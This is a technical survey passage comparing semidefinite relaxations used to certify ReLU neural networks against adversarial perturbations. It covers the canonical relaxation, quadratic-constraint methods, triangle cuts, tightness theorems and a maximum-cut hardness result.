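The third row follows from moving the input by +t and −t along a fixed direction. The average output then changes by t/2 times a sum in which each hidden neuron contributes its output weight times a non-negative number. Output weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum is negative with probability 1/2, which makes the bound infinite. Other directions can only raise the chance of an infinite bound.

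If the layer linear equations are missing, the constraints paired with them still limit the mismatch at each neuron to the size of its bias, which is at most 1. With two inputs of size at most 1 and weights of at most 1, each hidden output is then at most 3, and the network's output is at least −(10 × 3 + 1) = −31. A relative error of 100 is possible only if OPT lies within about 0.31 of zero, or if the plotted values are percentages. The caption's "order of 10²" is therefore doubtful for this case, although omitting the equations does weaken the bound by a limited amount.

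Brown and colleagues observe that no published relaxation they surveyed fully includes all three of the input linear equations, the layer self-quadratic constraints and Λ ≥ 0. Those relaxations still had much smaller gaps than the ones in this experiment, because they add strengthening constraints, mostly derived from upper and lower bounds on the neurons.

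## Which constraints the published semidefinite verifiers keep and omit

Brown and colleagues trace most published semidefinite verifiers to two constraint sets. The older is the canonical relaxation, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. The other comes from work on quadratic constraints in control theory. Both omit parts of the exact program and partly compensate in other ways.

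### The canonical relaxation

Let z be the outputs of a layer and h the values it reads from the layer before. The canonical relaxation requires

```
z ≥ 0,   z ≥ ẑ                   where ẑ stands for Wh + b
Λ[z, z] = Λ[z, ẑ]                for every neuron
Λ[h, h] ≤ (l + u)h − lu          for every entry of h, with bounds l ≤ h ≤ u
the lifted matrix of (inputs, hidden outputs, 1) is positive semidefinite
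```

Since z is λ⁺ and z − ẑ is λ⁻, the first line requires both parts to be non-negative, and the second is the complementarity constraint. The third line is the lifted form of (h − l)(u − h) ≥ 0. At the first layer h is the input, so this line describes the input box. At later layers it is a strengthening constraint, because the exact program already implies any valid bounds on the neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues compute these bounds by interval arithmetic, which propagates the input box one layer at a time. They bound only the inputs to each hidden layer, so the outputs of the last hidden layer have no such constraint, although Brown and colleagues include one there.

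The relaxation does not require Λ ≥ 0 and has no slack variables or separate negative parts. This makes it much smaller than the doubly non-negative relaxation. For the classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, its matrix has 985 rows instead of 3,557.

### What a bound constraint adds, in numbers

Consider one neuron z = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 0.1], and suppose the lifted matrix gives x the mean 0. The input constraint limits the mean of x² to

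```
(−1 + 0.1) · 0 − (−1)(0.1) = 0.1.
```

As before, a positive semidefinite matrix allows a mean output of up to half the sum of the mean and root mean square of x, which here is √0.1/2 ≈ 0.158. The triangle allows only 0.1 · (0 + 1)/1.1 ≈ 0.091, which is also the true maximum over mixtures of forward passes with mean input 0.

Adding the constraint z(u − z) ≥ 0 with u = 0.1 removes the difference. If p is the mean of z and A is Λ[z, z], the new constraint is A ≤ 0.1p. Complementarity and positive semidefiniteness give p² ≤ A − 10A². The right side increases with A in the relevant range, so substituting A = 0.1p gives p ≤ 0.1 − 0.1p, and therefore p ≤ 1/11 ≈ 0.091.

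The doubly non-negative relaxation needs no such addition. It contains the slack variable s = u − x, and the paired constraints make this equation hold in every factor. Hence

```
0 ≤ Λ[z, s] = uz − Λ[z, x] = uz − Λ[z, z],
```

where the last step uses complementarity. The right side is the lifted form of z(u − z), so Λ ≥ 0 already implies the constraint.

The same example shows that a change of variables can weaken a relaxation. Brown and colleagues rewrite the canonical relaxation with separate variables for λ⁺ and λ⁻, joined only by the linear layer equation. They conclude that the canonical relaxation omits the layer self-quadratic constraints, and they call the two forms equivalent. The forms are equivalent before lifting but not after. In the original form, ẑ is an abbreviation for Wh + b, so the layer equation holds in every factor, whereas in the rewritten form it holds only on average.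 The neuron can then have λ⁺ = 0.1 with share 1 − q and λ⁻ = 0.1(1 − q)/q with share q, while the input stays at 0. As q shrinks, the mean output approaches 0.1 instead of stopping at 0.091. Without the constraint z(u − z) ≥ 0, the original form still gives 0.158, but the rewritten form gives no finite bound.

### Why the canonical relaxation can be looser than the triangle

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l̂ < 0 < û, the triangle follows from two products:

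```
λ⁺(û − ẑ) ≥ 0,    λ⁻(ẑ − l̂) ≥ 0
```

With complementarity, their lifted forms give Λ[λ⁺, λ⁺] ≤ ûλ⁺ and Λ[λ⁻, λ⁻] ≤ −l̂λ⁻. Positive semidefiniteness requires (λ⁺)²/Λ[λ⁺, λ⁺] + (λ⁻)²/Λ[λ⁻, λ⁻] to be at most 1. Substituting these two bounds gives λ⁺/û + λ⁻/(−l̂) ≤ 1, which is the upper side of the triangle.

The canonical relaxation contains only the first product. This product bounds the neuron's output, whose lower limit is 0, so l̂ never appears. Suppose a hidden neuron subtracts 0.1 from an earlier output h in [0, 1.1], so its pre-activation value lies in [−0.1, 1], the mirror image of the previous interval. If h has mean 0.1, the canonical relaxation again allows a mean output of 0.158, while the triangle allows 0.091. This time z(û − z) ≥ 0 does not help, because it requires Λ[z, z] to be at most 0.158 and Λ[z, z] is only 0.05. Adding the missing product would restore the triangle's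 limit of 0.091.

The canonical relaxation can be loose even for a neuron that is always active, where the triangle relaxation is exact. If h lies in [0, 1] and the next neuron computes ReLU(h) = h, the canonical relaxation allows a mean output of 0.375 when h has mean 0.25.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) found that this weakness affects whole networks. On an ordinarily trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, the canonical relaxation verified fewer images than the triangle relaxation at perturbation sizes of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer.

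The canonical relaxation is strongest where many neurons share the same inputs. In an example from Raghunathan and colleagues, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs in [−ε, ε], and the objective is the sum of their outputs. The true maximum is 2ε, the triangle relaxation gives 3ε, and the semidefinite bound is (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε. The triangle relaxation treats the two pre-activation values as if both could vary fully at once. In the lifted matrix, their mean squares add up to twice the sum of those of x₁ and x₂, so one can be large only if the other is small. Requiring Λ ≥ 0 would rule out the solution that gives the semidefinite bound, because its entry for the product of the first neuron's negative part and the slack x₂ + ε is negative.

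The semidefinite bound's advantage over the triangle bound provably grows with network size. For m hidden neurons and d inputs in [−1, 1], with weights of +1 or −1 chosen at random, the triangle bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the triangle bound therefore grows at least as fast as d², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than d^1.5.

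### The 2018 results

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three digit classifiers, none of them trained with their relaxation, on 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. They compared the certificates with the results of a gradient-based attack, which searches for misclassified inputs and so gives a lower bound on the true error. On an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers, the attack succeeded on 9% of images. The semidefinite relaxation left 18% of images uncertified, and the triangle relaxation certified none.

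The other two networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. On the one trained to do well under a linear relaxation, the semidefinite bound left 20% uncertified and the triangle bound left 22%. On the one trained with a bound on its gradient, the semidefinite bound left 20% uncertified and the triangle bound left 97%. The semidefinite bound took about 25 minutes per image and the triangle bound took about 5.

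At the time, these were notable certificates for networks that had not been trained for the verifier. They depended on the hidden-layer bounds, without which more than 90% of the images remained uncertified.

### Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) starts from the dual side. It uses the S-procedure, which proves an inequality on a set by combining quadratic inequalities that hold there. To prove cᵀy ≥ β, the procedure subtracts non-negative multiples of the known inequalities from cᵀy − β and checks that the remainder is non-negative everywhere. This holds if the remainder's matrix is positive semidefinite, so finding the multipliers is a semidefinite program. Each multiplier corresponds to one constraint on the lifted matrix.

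In the account of Brown and colleagues, the method describes inputs and neurons by infinite families of inequalities. The input family is

```
Σ Γᵢⱼ (Aᵢx − aᵢ)(Aⱼx − aⱼ) ≥ 0     over i ≠ j, for all Γᵢⱼ ≥ 0.
```

Setting one multiplier to 1 and the others to 0 shows that every product must be non-negative. Conversely, if every product is non-negative, so is every such sum. The infinite family is therefore equivalent to a finite list with one product for each pair of input inequalities. A two-dimensional box has four inequalities and six products.

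The same reasoning reduces the ReLU family to

```
λ⁺ ≥ 0,   λ⁻ ≥ 0,   λ⁺λ⁻ = 0                for every neuron
(λₐ⁺ − λ_b⁺)(λₐ⁻ − λ_b⁻) ≤ 0                for every pair of neurons a, b
```

Complementarity is an equation because its multiplier may have either sign. The last line says that the slope of ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1. After complementarity removes two of its four terms, its lifted form is

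```
Λ[λₐ⁺, λ_b⁻] + Λ[λ_b⁺, λₐ⁻] ≥ 0.
```

Brown and colleagues split this constraint on the sum into two, one for each entry. For a true network state, both products are non-negative, so the split changes nothing. But a lifted matrix could have the entries 2 and −1, which satisfy the constraint on the sum but not both separate constraints. The split version is therefore tighter than the method it describes.

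Their final program also has a sign error. The lifted input products should be at least −aᵢaⱼ, but the printed right-hand side is aᵢaⱼ. For x in [−1, 1], the printed constraint requires the mean of x² to be at most −1, which is impossible. A minimisation with no feasible point has the value +∞, so a verifier that copied the formula would declare every network safe.

The method has no linear input constraints, but this omission costs less than it seems. For a single input in [l, u],

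```
(u − l)(u − x) = (u − x)² + (u − x)(x − l).
```

The lifted square is non-negative in any positive semidefinite matrix, and the other term is one of the listed products. The mean of x is therefore at most u and, similarly, at least l. The same argument applies to the input box in the canonical relaxation.

### When products of inequalities are redundant

The products in the input family are cross-quadratic constraints, which the doubly non-negative relaxation already implies by Corollary 4.2.2 of Brown and colleagues. They are not redundant in the published verifiers, which lack the slack variables or the condition Λ ≥ 0, because each product restores one of the missing non-negative entries. The corollary covers only inequalities that are already in the program, so it does not make bounds on hidden neurons redundant.

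The doubly non-negative relaxation does, however, supply such bounds in the first hidden layer. For inputs in a box, û − ẑ and ẑ − l̂ are non-negative combinations of the input slack variables. The products λ⁺(û − ẑ) and λ⁻(ẑ − l̂) are therefore non-negative combinations of entries of Λ. Those entries are themselves non-negative, so every first-layer neuron satisfies the triangle relaxation without a separate constraint. The argument fails at the second layer because its inputs are ReLU outputs. The distance from such an output to its upper bound is û − ẑ − λ⁻, in which λ⁻ has a negative coefficient.

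### Adding the triangle to the canonical relaxation

Batten and colleagues add the upper side of the triangle relaxation to the canonical relaxation as a linear constraint on the lifted matrix. With the same neuron bounds, the combined relaxation is at least as tight as either one alone.

Brown and colleagues distinguish four ways this triangle cut can act on a neuron. The table illustrates them for the bounds −1 and 0.1. "ReLU output" is the mean after applying ReLU to each factor separately.

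| Effect of the cut | Pre-activation values | Largest output without the cut | Limit set by the cut | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightens the bound and keeps the ReLU output | 0.1 (share 10/11), −1 (share 1/11) | 0.158 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Has no effect | 0.1 and −0.1, half each | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.05 |
| Leaves no feasible output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.109 | 0.2 |
| Tightens the bound and excludes the ReLU output | 0.5 and −0.5, half each | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.25 |

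The third case occurs exactly when the mean pre-activation value lies outside its bounds, so the cut also enforces those bounds on average. In the fourth case, the cut correctly forbids what ReLU would compute, because the value 0.5 exceeds the upper bound of 0.1 and no forward pass produces it. The relaxation cannot forbid this value in an individual factor, so the cut limits the mean output instead. The false pre-activation values remain feasible, but with a smaller output than ReLU would give.

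Batten and colleagues also replace the single large matrix with one smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. Consecutive matrices must agree on all entries for the layer they share. The bound does not change, because every constraint involves only neighbouring layers and a theorem on sparse matrices guarantees that the small positive semidefinite matrices can be completed to a large one. The theorem does not guarantee that the filled-in entries are nonnegative, so the split may loosen the bound if the verifier also requires Λ ≥ 0 between distant layers.

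A faster version requires adjacent matrices to agree only on the means of the shared neurons. On a network labelled 6×100, with hidden layers of 100 neurons, it certified 24 of 100 images, compared with 75 for the full version and 21 for the triangle relaxation. So most of the full version's advantage over the triangle relaxation on this network came from passing second moments from one layer to the next.

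### Adding products between layers

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, start from this layer-wise relaxation and multiply bounds on one layer by bounds on the next. For hidden outputs h in [0, u] and z in [0, v], the new constraints are

```
Λ[z, h] ≥ 0,    uz − Λ[z, h] ≥ 0,    vh − Λ[z, h] ≥ 0.
```

The first is part of Λ ≥ 0. The others are cross-quadratic constraints, which would be redundant in a doubly non-negative relaxation with a slack variable for each bound. A network has many of these constraints, so the algorithm adds them in stages, starting with those that involve the largest weights. On random networks, the first 20% gave most of the improvement.

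Lan and colleagues leave out products within a layer that they consider redundant, among them Λ[z₁, z₂] ≥ 0 for two neurons of the same hidden layer. They say that positive semidefiniteness and the bound constraints already imply it. This is true when the two neurons are the same, but not in general. Let z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], and take the following factors in the order (x, z₁, z₂, weight):

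```
(0, 0.15, 0.15, 1),    (0.5, 0.25, −0.25, 0),    (0, 0.2, −0.2, 0)
```

The matrix satisfies complementarity, the bounds, the triangle and all the added products once x is shifted to be non-negative, as the method assumes, but Λ[z₁, z₂] is −0.08. Omitting the constraint Λ[z₁, z₂] ≥ 0 can matter in the next layer. A neuron whose pre-activation is z₁ − z₂ has a mean squared pre-activation of 0.41, which would be at most 0.25 if Λ[z₁, z₂] were non-negative.

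The added products nevertheless improved the results considerably. The table shows what percentage of the first 100 test images were certified. "Interval" and "symbolic" are two ways of computing neuron bounds, and symbolic bounds are tighter in deep networks.

| Network | Attack fails | Triangle | Batten and colleagues, interval | Batten and colleagues, symbolic | Lan and colleagues, interval | Lan and colleagues, symbolic |
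|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 94 | 65 | 80 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| Linear-relaxation training (2018) | 80 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Gradient-bound training (2018) | 84 | 35 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 6×100 | 91 | 21 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 90 |
| 9×100 | 86 | 18 | 22 | 35 | 56 | 70 |

The two interval columns allow the fairest comparison because they use the same bounds and images. The products raised the certified share from 60% to 82% on the 6×100 network and from 22% to 56% on the 9×100 network. With symbolic bounds, the method certified as many images as survived the attack on each of the three 2018 networks, so no verifier could certify more of this sample. The method took up to three hours per image.

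Comparisons across papers are less reliable. The triangle relaxation certified 3% of images for the network with gradient-bound training in a 2018 paper but 35% in a 2021 paper. Better neuron bounds cannot explain the difference, because the network has one hidden layer and interval bounds are already exact for such networks.

Other work changes the search or the input set. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) repeatedly adds constraints that exclude the current false solution, and its gap shrinks to zero as iterations increase. Brown and colleagues describe this as a form of branch-and-bound, with narrower bound constraints for each case. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) treats inputs in a ball, which ordinary bound propagation encloses in a box. The minimum of −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is −√2 on the unit ball but −2 on the enclosing box. The SDP-CROWN relaxation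 uses the ball directly and can tighten the linear bound for n neurons by a factor of up to √n.

### The constraint sets side by side

The table compares four constraint sets with the exact program. "By substitution" means ẑ stands for Wh + b, so every factor satisfies the layer equation.

| Constraint | Canonical (2018) | Fazlyab and colleagues | Batten and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
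| Input linear | Partly: inequality holds on average | Partly: inequality holds on average | As canonical | As canonical |
| Input self-quadratic | Omitted; product of each input's two bounds instead | Omitted; products of all pairs of input inequalities instead | As canonical | As canonical |
| Layer linear | Kept, by substitution | Kept | Kept, by substitution | Kept, by substitution |
| Layer self-quadratic | No separate equation, but enforced by substitution | Omitted in Brown and colleagues' version | As canonical | As canonical |
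| Complementarity | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Λ ≥ 0 | Omitted | Partly: sums of two entries | Omitted | Partly: products between adjacent layers |
| Strengthening constraints | Bounds on hidden outputs | None in Brown and colleagues' version | Bounds on hidden outputs, triangle | Bounds on hidden outputs, triangle, products of bounds |

### The comparison on 100 random networks

Brown and colleagues compared the doubly non-negative relaxation with the first three of these verifiers on the same 100 networks they had used to test removing constraints. The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact and typically the tightest. The methods of Batten and colleagues and of Fazlyab and colleagues were sometimes exact, but the canonical relaxation never was. All three verifiers had median gaps "orders of magnitudes larger" than that of the doubly non-negative relaxation, though the text gives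 no median values. The comparison did not include the method of Lan and colleagues.

The ranking follows largely from theory. These networks have one hidden layer and inputs in a box, so the doubly non-negative relaxation implies the input products, the bounds on hidden outputs and the triangle. Its feasible matrices therefore satisfy every constraint of the other three methods, and its exact bound cannot be looser than theirs. Any instance where its computed bound was looser must reflect solver error. This guarantee doesn't extend to deeper networks, because the relaxation doesn't necessarily imply the triangle after the first hidden layer.

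Brown and colleagues say that strengthening constraints explain why the published methods outperform the relaxations with a constraint removed. The bounds on hidden outputs are important, as the 2018 experiment without them showed. But the comparison does not establish that strengthening constraints make up for missing layer self-quadratic constraints, because Brown and colleagues do not say which form of each method they gave the solver.

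The solver probably did not receive the printed form of the method of Fazlyab and colleagues. The printed form has neither layer self-quadratic constraints nor bounds on hidden neurons, so its bound is −∞ on almost every network of this kind, for the same reason as in the removal experiment. Yet the method was sometimes exact. If the solver received a form that uses substitution, every factor satisfied the layer equations, and the good results would come partly from constraints that Brown and colleagues list as missing.

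## Which networks and input sets give an exact semidefinite bound

The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact on the random networks of Brown and colleagues, but that experiment does not show how to tell in advance which networks will give an exact bound. Several theorems give conditions that guarantee exactness, mostly for relaxations that omit Λ ≥ 0. They cover networks with one hidden layer, and most require the neurons to interact little or not at all. The bound can be inexact even for a network with ten neurons and five inputs.

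### One neuron as a projection onto a hyperbola

The attack problem asks for the input nearest to a given x̂ that a classifier gets wrong. Its optimal distance measures the network's robustness, and a relaxation gives a lower bound on it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies a least-squares version, in which the last hidden layer must come within ρ of a target output y:

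```
minimise |x − x̂|    subject to  |f(x) − y| ≤ ρ
```

Misclassification is a half-space condition. A half-space is the limit of larger and larger balls, so the original problem is the limit of this one as the radius ρ grows.

Zhang uses the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues without bounds on the neurons, and calls it tight if its only solution is a rank-one matrix, which gives the nearest attack. This is a stronger condition than a zero relaxation gap. In the one-neuron example, which maximises ReLU(x) − x/2 over [−1, 1], the bound is exact, but the relaxation is not tight in this sense because there are two optimal inputs.

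For a single neuron, the earlier picture of a ReLU as a sphere applies. Let ξ again be the vector of the factors' weights, and collect their inputs in a vector x. The component of x along ξ is the mean input m, and the length d of the remaining part is the spread of the input across the factors. An actual input has d = 0. The relaxed ReLU lets the output vector lie anywhere in the ball whose diameter runs from 0 to x, as long as its mean is at least that of the true ReLU. If y > ρ, it can therefore come within ρ of the target when m ≤ y + ρ and

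```
|yξ − x/2| − |x|/2 ≤ ρ.
```

Doubling both sides gives a condition on the distances from x to the two points 2yξ and 0, whose difference may be at most 2ρ. The boundary is a branch of a hyperbola with these points as foci:

```
m = y − ρ√(1 + d²/(y² − ρ²))
```

The relaxed problem is to find the permitted point nearest to x̂ξ. The relaxation is tight exactly when that point lies on the hyperbola's axis, where d = 0. Zhang proves that this holds if and only if ρ ≥ |y| or ρ < y/(1 − min(0, x̂/y)). With y = 1, the relaxation is loose exactly when x̂ is negative and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1.

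When y = 1, x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.8, the output must be at least 0.2, so the nearest allowed input is 0.2 and the true distance is 1.2. The relaxation instead returns √1.08 ≈ 1.04, the distance to the point with m = −0.28 and d ≈ 0.75, which is closer because the hyperbola bends towards x̂ on both sides of its axis. At that point the mean output is 0.24, although ReLU would map the negative mean input to 0.

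This failure can occur even when verification is easy. Whenever ρ < y, every permitted output is positive, so the neuron is always active and the true problem is linear. The relaxation loses accuracy because it has no constraint requiring the neuron to be active.

### What the one-layer theorem covers

For a full hidden layer without biases, the relaxed problem projects several vectors onto an intersection of hyperboloids, one for each neuron. Zhang proves tightness in two cases. In the first, x̂ already meets the condition and the distance is 0. The second requires

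```
ρ < y_min / (2(1 + κ))    and    max |(Wx̂ − y)ᵢ| < y_min² / (2ρκ)
```

where y_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. In words, the target must lie well inside the region where every neuron is active, and x̂ must not be too far from it.

These assumptions are restrictive, although Zhang describes them as mild. Since κ is at least 1, ρ must be less than a quarter of y_min, so every hidden neuron is active at every permitted input. The constraint then becomes |Wx − y| ≤ ρ, and the problem is convex before any relaxation. The matrix WWᵀ must also be invertible, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs. The theorem therefore shows that the relaxation is exact on certain easy problems, but it does not cover problems where neurons can switch between active and inactive.

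In Zhang's experiments on handwritten digits, the relaxation is exact more often than the theorem guarantees, at least when the target is another image's hidden-layer output. The experiments count how often the solution is numerically rank one. On a convolutional network cut off after its first layer, this happened in all 1,000 instances, apart from trouble at very large and very small ρ. The relaxation was also usually tight for one layer of a fully connected network, with failures mostly at intermediate ρ. The theorem explains neither result, because both first layers have more neurons than inputs (50 against 49 in the fully connected one).

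The results for the original attack problem are less favourable. On a one-layer classifier, Zhang moved the target away so that the ball approached the half-space. The relaxation was tight for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ above 60, but loose between 0.4 and 60. Even there, the mean input of the relaxed solution was a valid attack, so its distance from x̂ gave an upper bound on the robustness margin.

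### Single neurons, ellipsoids and diagonal weights

DeepSDP, the quadratic-constraint method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, bounds a network's output over a fixed input set. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) apply the same test to it, checking whether the solution vectors all point along ξ. They prove that the relaxation is tight for networks with one hidden layer in three cases: a single neuron, an ellipsoidal input set, and a box input set with a diagonal weight matrix.

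The semidefinite bound can be inexact even for a single neuron. Suppose we maximise ReLU(x) over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The basic relaxation allows an output of up to half the sum of the mean m and the root mean square of x, and it limits the mean square to (l + u)m − lu. At m = u this gives the exact value u. If −l > 3u, lowering m slightly from u lets the root mean square rise by more than m falls, so the bound increases. On [−1, 0.1] the relaxation gives 0.168 instead of 0.1. A theorem that this relaxation is exact for a single neuron therefore needs an assumption that excludes such intervals.

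If W is diagonal, the problem reduces to single neurons, because each neuron takes one input that no other neuron uses and the objective is a sum of one-neuron objectives. The lifted matrices for the separate neurons always combine into one large positive semidefinite matrix, as if the neurons were statistically independent. The relaxation's bound is therefore the sum of the one-neuron bounds, and it is exact if each of them is exact.

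### Neurons that share inputs in pairs

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, let neurons share inputs. Their input-sharing graph has a vertex for each unstable neuron and an edge between any two that share an input. Diagonal weights give a graph with no edges. Their theorem covers matchings, which are graphs where each vertex has at most one edge.

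Their appendix gives an example with four inputs in [−1, 1] and four hidden neurons:

```
v₁ = u₁/2 + u₂        v₂ = −u₁/2 + u₃
v₃ = u₄               v₄ = u₂ + 2

maximise  x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + x₄,    where xⱼ = ReLU(vⱼ)
```

The fourth neuron is always active, so x₄ = u₂ + 2 and the neuron is left out of the graph. Neurons 1 and 2 share u₁, so the only edge connects them, and neuron 3 is isolated.

The objective splits accordingly into the constant 2, the part x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂ for the edge, and −x₃ for the isolated neuron. These parts share no variables, so one can maximise them separately. The maximum of −x₃ is 0. For the edge, the bounds u₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ 1 + u₁/2 and x₂ ≤ 1 − u₁/2 give x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂ ≤ 4 − u₁/2, which is largest at u₁ = −1, where it equals 9/2. The total is 13/2, and the input (−1, 1, 1, −1) attains it.

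Every edge must also satisfy the regular rank-one condition. First, both neurons must depend on their shared inputs through the same linear combination, which is u₁ in the example. Second, whatever the shared inputs are, each neuron's private inputs must be able to make its pre-activation value positive or negative. In the example, the private input moves this value by up to 1 in either direction, and the shared input moves it by only 1/2. A neuron without private inputs never meets the second requirement, so even |x₁ − x₂| written as two ReLUs is excluded.

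The relaxation is larger than those considered so far. To prove an upper bound γ, it looks for an identity

```
γ − objective = σ₀ + Σ σₗgₗ + Σ τᵣhᵣ
```

where gₗ ≥ 0 are the problem's inequalities, hᵣ = 0 are its equations, the σ are sums of squares, and the τ are arbitrary polynomials. At order 2, each term may have degree up to 4, so the corresponding lifted matrix contains products of up to four variables. "Block-sparse" means that each connected component of the graph has its own identity, and adding these identities proves the bound for the whole network.

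One neuron shows what the higher degree gains. If its pre-activation value ẑ is at most û, complementarity implies

```
û λ⁺(û − λ⁺) = (û − λ⁺)² λ⁺ + (λ⁺)² (û − ẑ).
```

Each term on the right is a square times an inequality constraint of the problem, so the order-2 relaxation implies λ⁺(û − λ⁺) ≥ 0. A mirrored identity gives the corresponding inequality for λ⁻. Together, these two inequalities imply the upper side of the triangle, as shown earlier. The order-2 relaxation is therefore exact for one neuron with one input and every linear objective, including on the interval [−1, 0.1].

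For an edge, Azuma and colleagues fix the shared combination, which makes the two neurons independent. At each end of the shared combination's range, each neuron's convex hull is the usual triangle. The second part of the rank-one condition ensures that each triangle keeps all three corners, and the hull of the whole edge consists of the mixtures of the two end states. Every linear inequality for the pair is then a sum of inequalities for the single neurons. For this reduction to apply, the objective may contain inputs only through the combinations that the neurons use. The example meets this condition because its edge objective contains only u₂, the private part of neuron 1.

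The proof then assumes that every valid linear inequality for one neuron on a box has an order-2 identity, and it cites the 2025 theorem for this. That step fails when the neuron has two inputs. For neuron 1 alone, x₁ ≤ 1 + u₁/2 holds on the whole box, with equality wherever u₂ = 1. Suppose an identity proved it:

1. Along u₂ = 1 with x₁ = v₁, the left side is 0, so every term on the right must be 0. Only the multipliers of 1 − u₂ and x₁ − v₁ can be non-zero there, because these two inequalities hold with equality.
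2. An identity between polynomials holds outside the box too, so the same is true at u₁ = −2, where x₁ = v₁ = 0.
3. Lower u₂ slightly from that point. On the branch x₁ = v₁, the left side rises at rate 1, so the multiplier of 1 − u₂ must be 1.
4. On the branch x₁ = 0, the left side stays at 0. But the right side rises at a rate of at least 1, since the multiplier of x₁ − v₁ cannot be negative.

This is a contradiction, so no identity of any degree exists. The counterexample affects the theorem itself, because a network can meet the stated conditions and have an always-active neuron that contributes −u₁/2 to the objective. The maximum of x₁ − u₁/2 is then 1, and the bounds approach 1 as the order grows, but no finite order proves that 1 is the maximum. The theorem therefore needs a further restriction on the objective. In the counterexample, a whole segment of inputs is optimal, whereas the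 edge part of the appendix example, x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂, has a single optimum. For that part, a solver found an order-2 identity with coefficients correct to within 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is good numerical evidence of exactness for that example but not a proof.

### A one-layer network with a gap

Neurons that share inputs more freely can defeat the canonical relaxation even in a small network. Arrange five inputs in a ring, each in [−1, 1], and maximise the sum of the differences between neighbours:

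```
|x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₅| + |x₅ − x₁|
```

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), this is a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, weights of 1 and −1, and no biases. Each neuron shares an input with five others, so the input-sharing graph is far from a matching.

**The exact value is 8.** The sum is convex, so some corner of the box attains the maximum. At a corner every input is 1 or −1, and a pair of neighbours contributes 2 if their signs differ and 0 otherwise. Going once around the ring returns to the starting sign, so the number of sign changes is even. With five pairs it is at most 4.

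The **triangle relaxation** gives a bound of 10. Each pre-activation value t lies in [−2, 2], so the relaxation limits ReLU(t) to at most (t + 2)/2 and ReLU(−t) to at most (−t + 2)/2. These two limits add up to 2 for every t. All five pairs can reach 2 at once, for instance when every input is 0.

The canonical relaxation gives 10 sin(2π/5) ≈ 9.51. It replaces each input with a vector xᵢ of length at most 1, because it limits the input's mean square to 1. For a pair with difference t = xᵢ − xⱼ, the mean outputs of the two ReLUs are at most (ξ·t + |t|)/2 and (−ξ·t + |t|)/2. Both can reach these limits together, so their maximum sum is |t|. The relaxation therefore maximises the same sum of distances, but over vectors in a ball instead of numbers in an interval.

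If the five vectors lie on a circle perpendicular to ξ, with neighbours 144° apart, each distance is 2 sin 72° ≈ 1.902 and the five distances sum to 9.51. This is the largest possible sum. The sum of the squared distances is at most 5 times the largest eigenvalue of the ring's Laplacian matrix, which is 2 − 2 cos 144° ≈ 3.618, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the distances is at most 5√3.618 ≈ 9.51.

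Adding the triangle constraints does not rule out this solution, because they limit each mean output to 1 and here each is only 0.951. Bounds on the hidden outputs do not rule it out either.

### Maximum cut

The ring is a special case of a network that can be built from any graph. The network has one input in [−1, 1] for each vertex, and its output is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges. The maximum again occurs at a corner, where the signs divide the vertices into two groups and every edge between the groups contributes 2. The network's maximum is therefore twice the graph's maximum cut, which is the largest possible number of edges between two such groups.

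Finding this number is NP-hard, and the network's maximum is an even integer, so an approximation with an error below 1 identifies it. By the same reasoning as for 3-SAT, no relaxation that can be constructed in polynomial time is exact on all these networks unless P = NP. That includes the doubly non-negative relaxation and each fixed level of Parrilo's hierarchy. Sälzer and Lange had already shown that the problem is hard with one hidden layer. It remains hard for the cut networks, where each neuron only subtracts one input from another.

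Zhang traces the geometry of these relaxations to Goemans and Williamson's 1995 method for maximum cut. Applied directly to the ring, their relaxation gives about 4.52 for the cut, or 9.05 on the network's scale, which is tighter than 9.51. Their relaxation uses |xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2 where the network uses |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The two are equal at a corner, but the squared form is never larger for vectors in the unit ball. Expressing the problem as a ReLU network therefore loses some accuracy, separately from any loss caused by the choice of cone.

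The same idea shows that, unless P = NP, no tractable relaxation is exact for all one-layer networks with ellipsoidal input sets. The network has one input for each edge of the graph, and the inputs are restricted to the unit ball. Each vertex's value is the absolute value of the sum of its edges' inputs, with each input taking opposite signs at the two ends of its edge. The largest possible sum of the vertex values is 2√C, where C is the maximum cut, so an exact bound would give C. The 2026 paper states its ellipsoidal result for a single neuron, where this obstacle does not arise.

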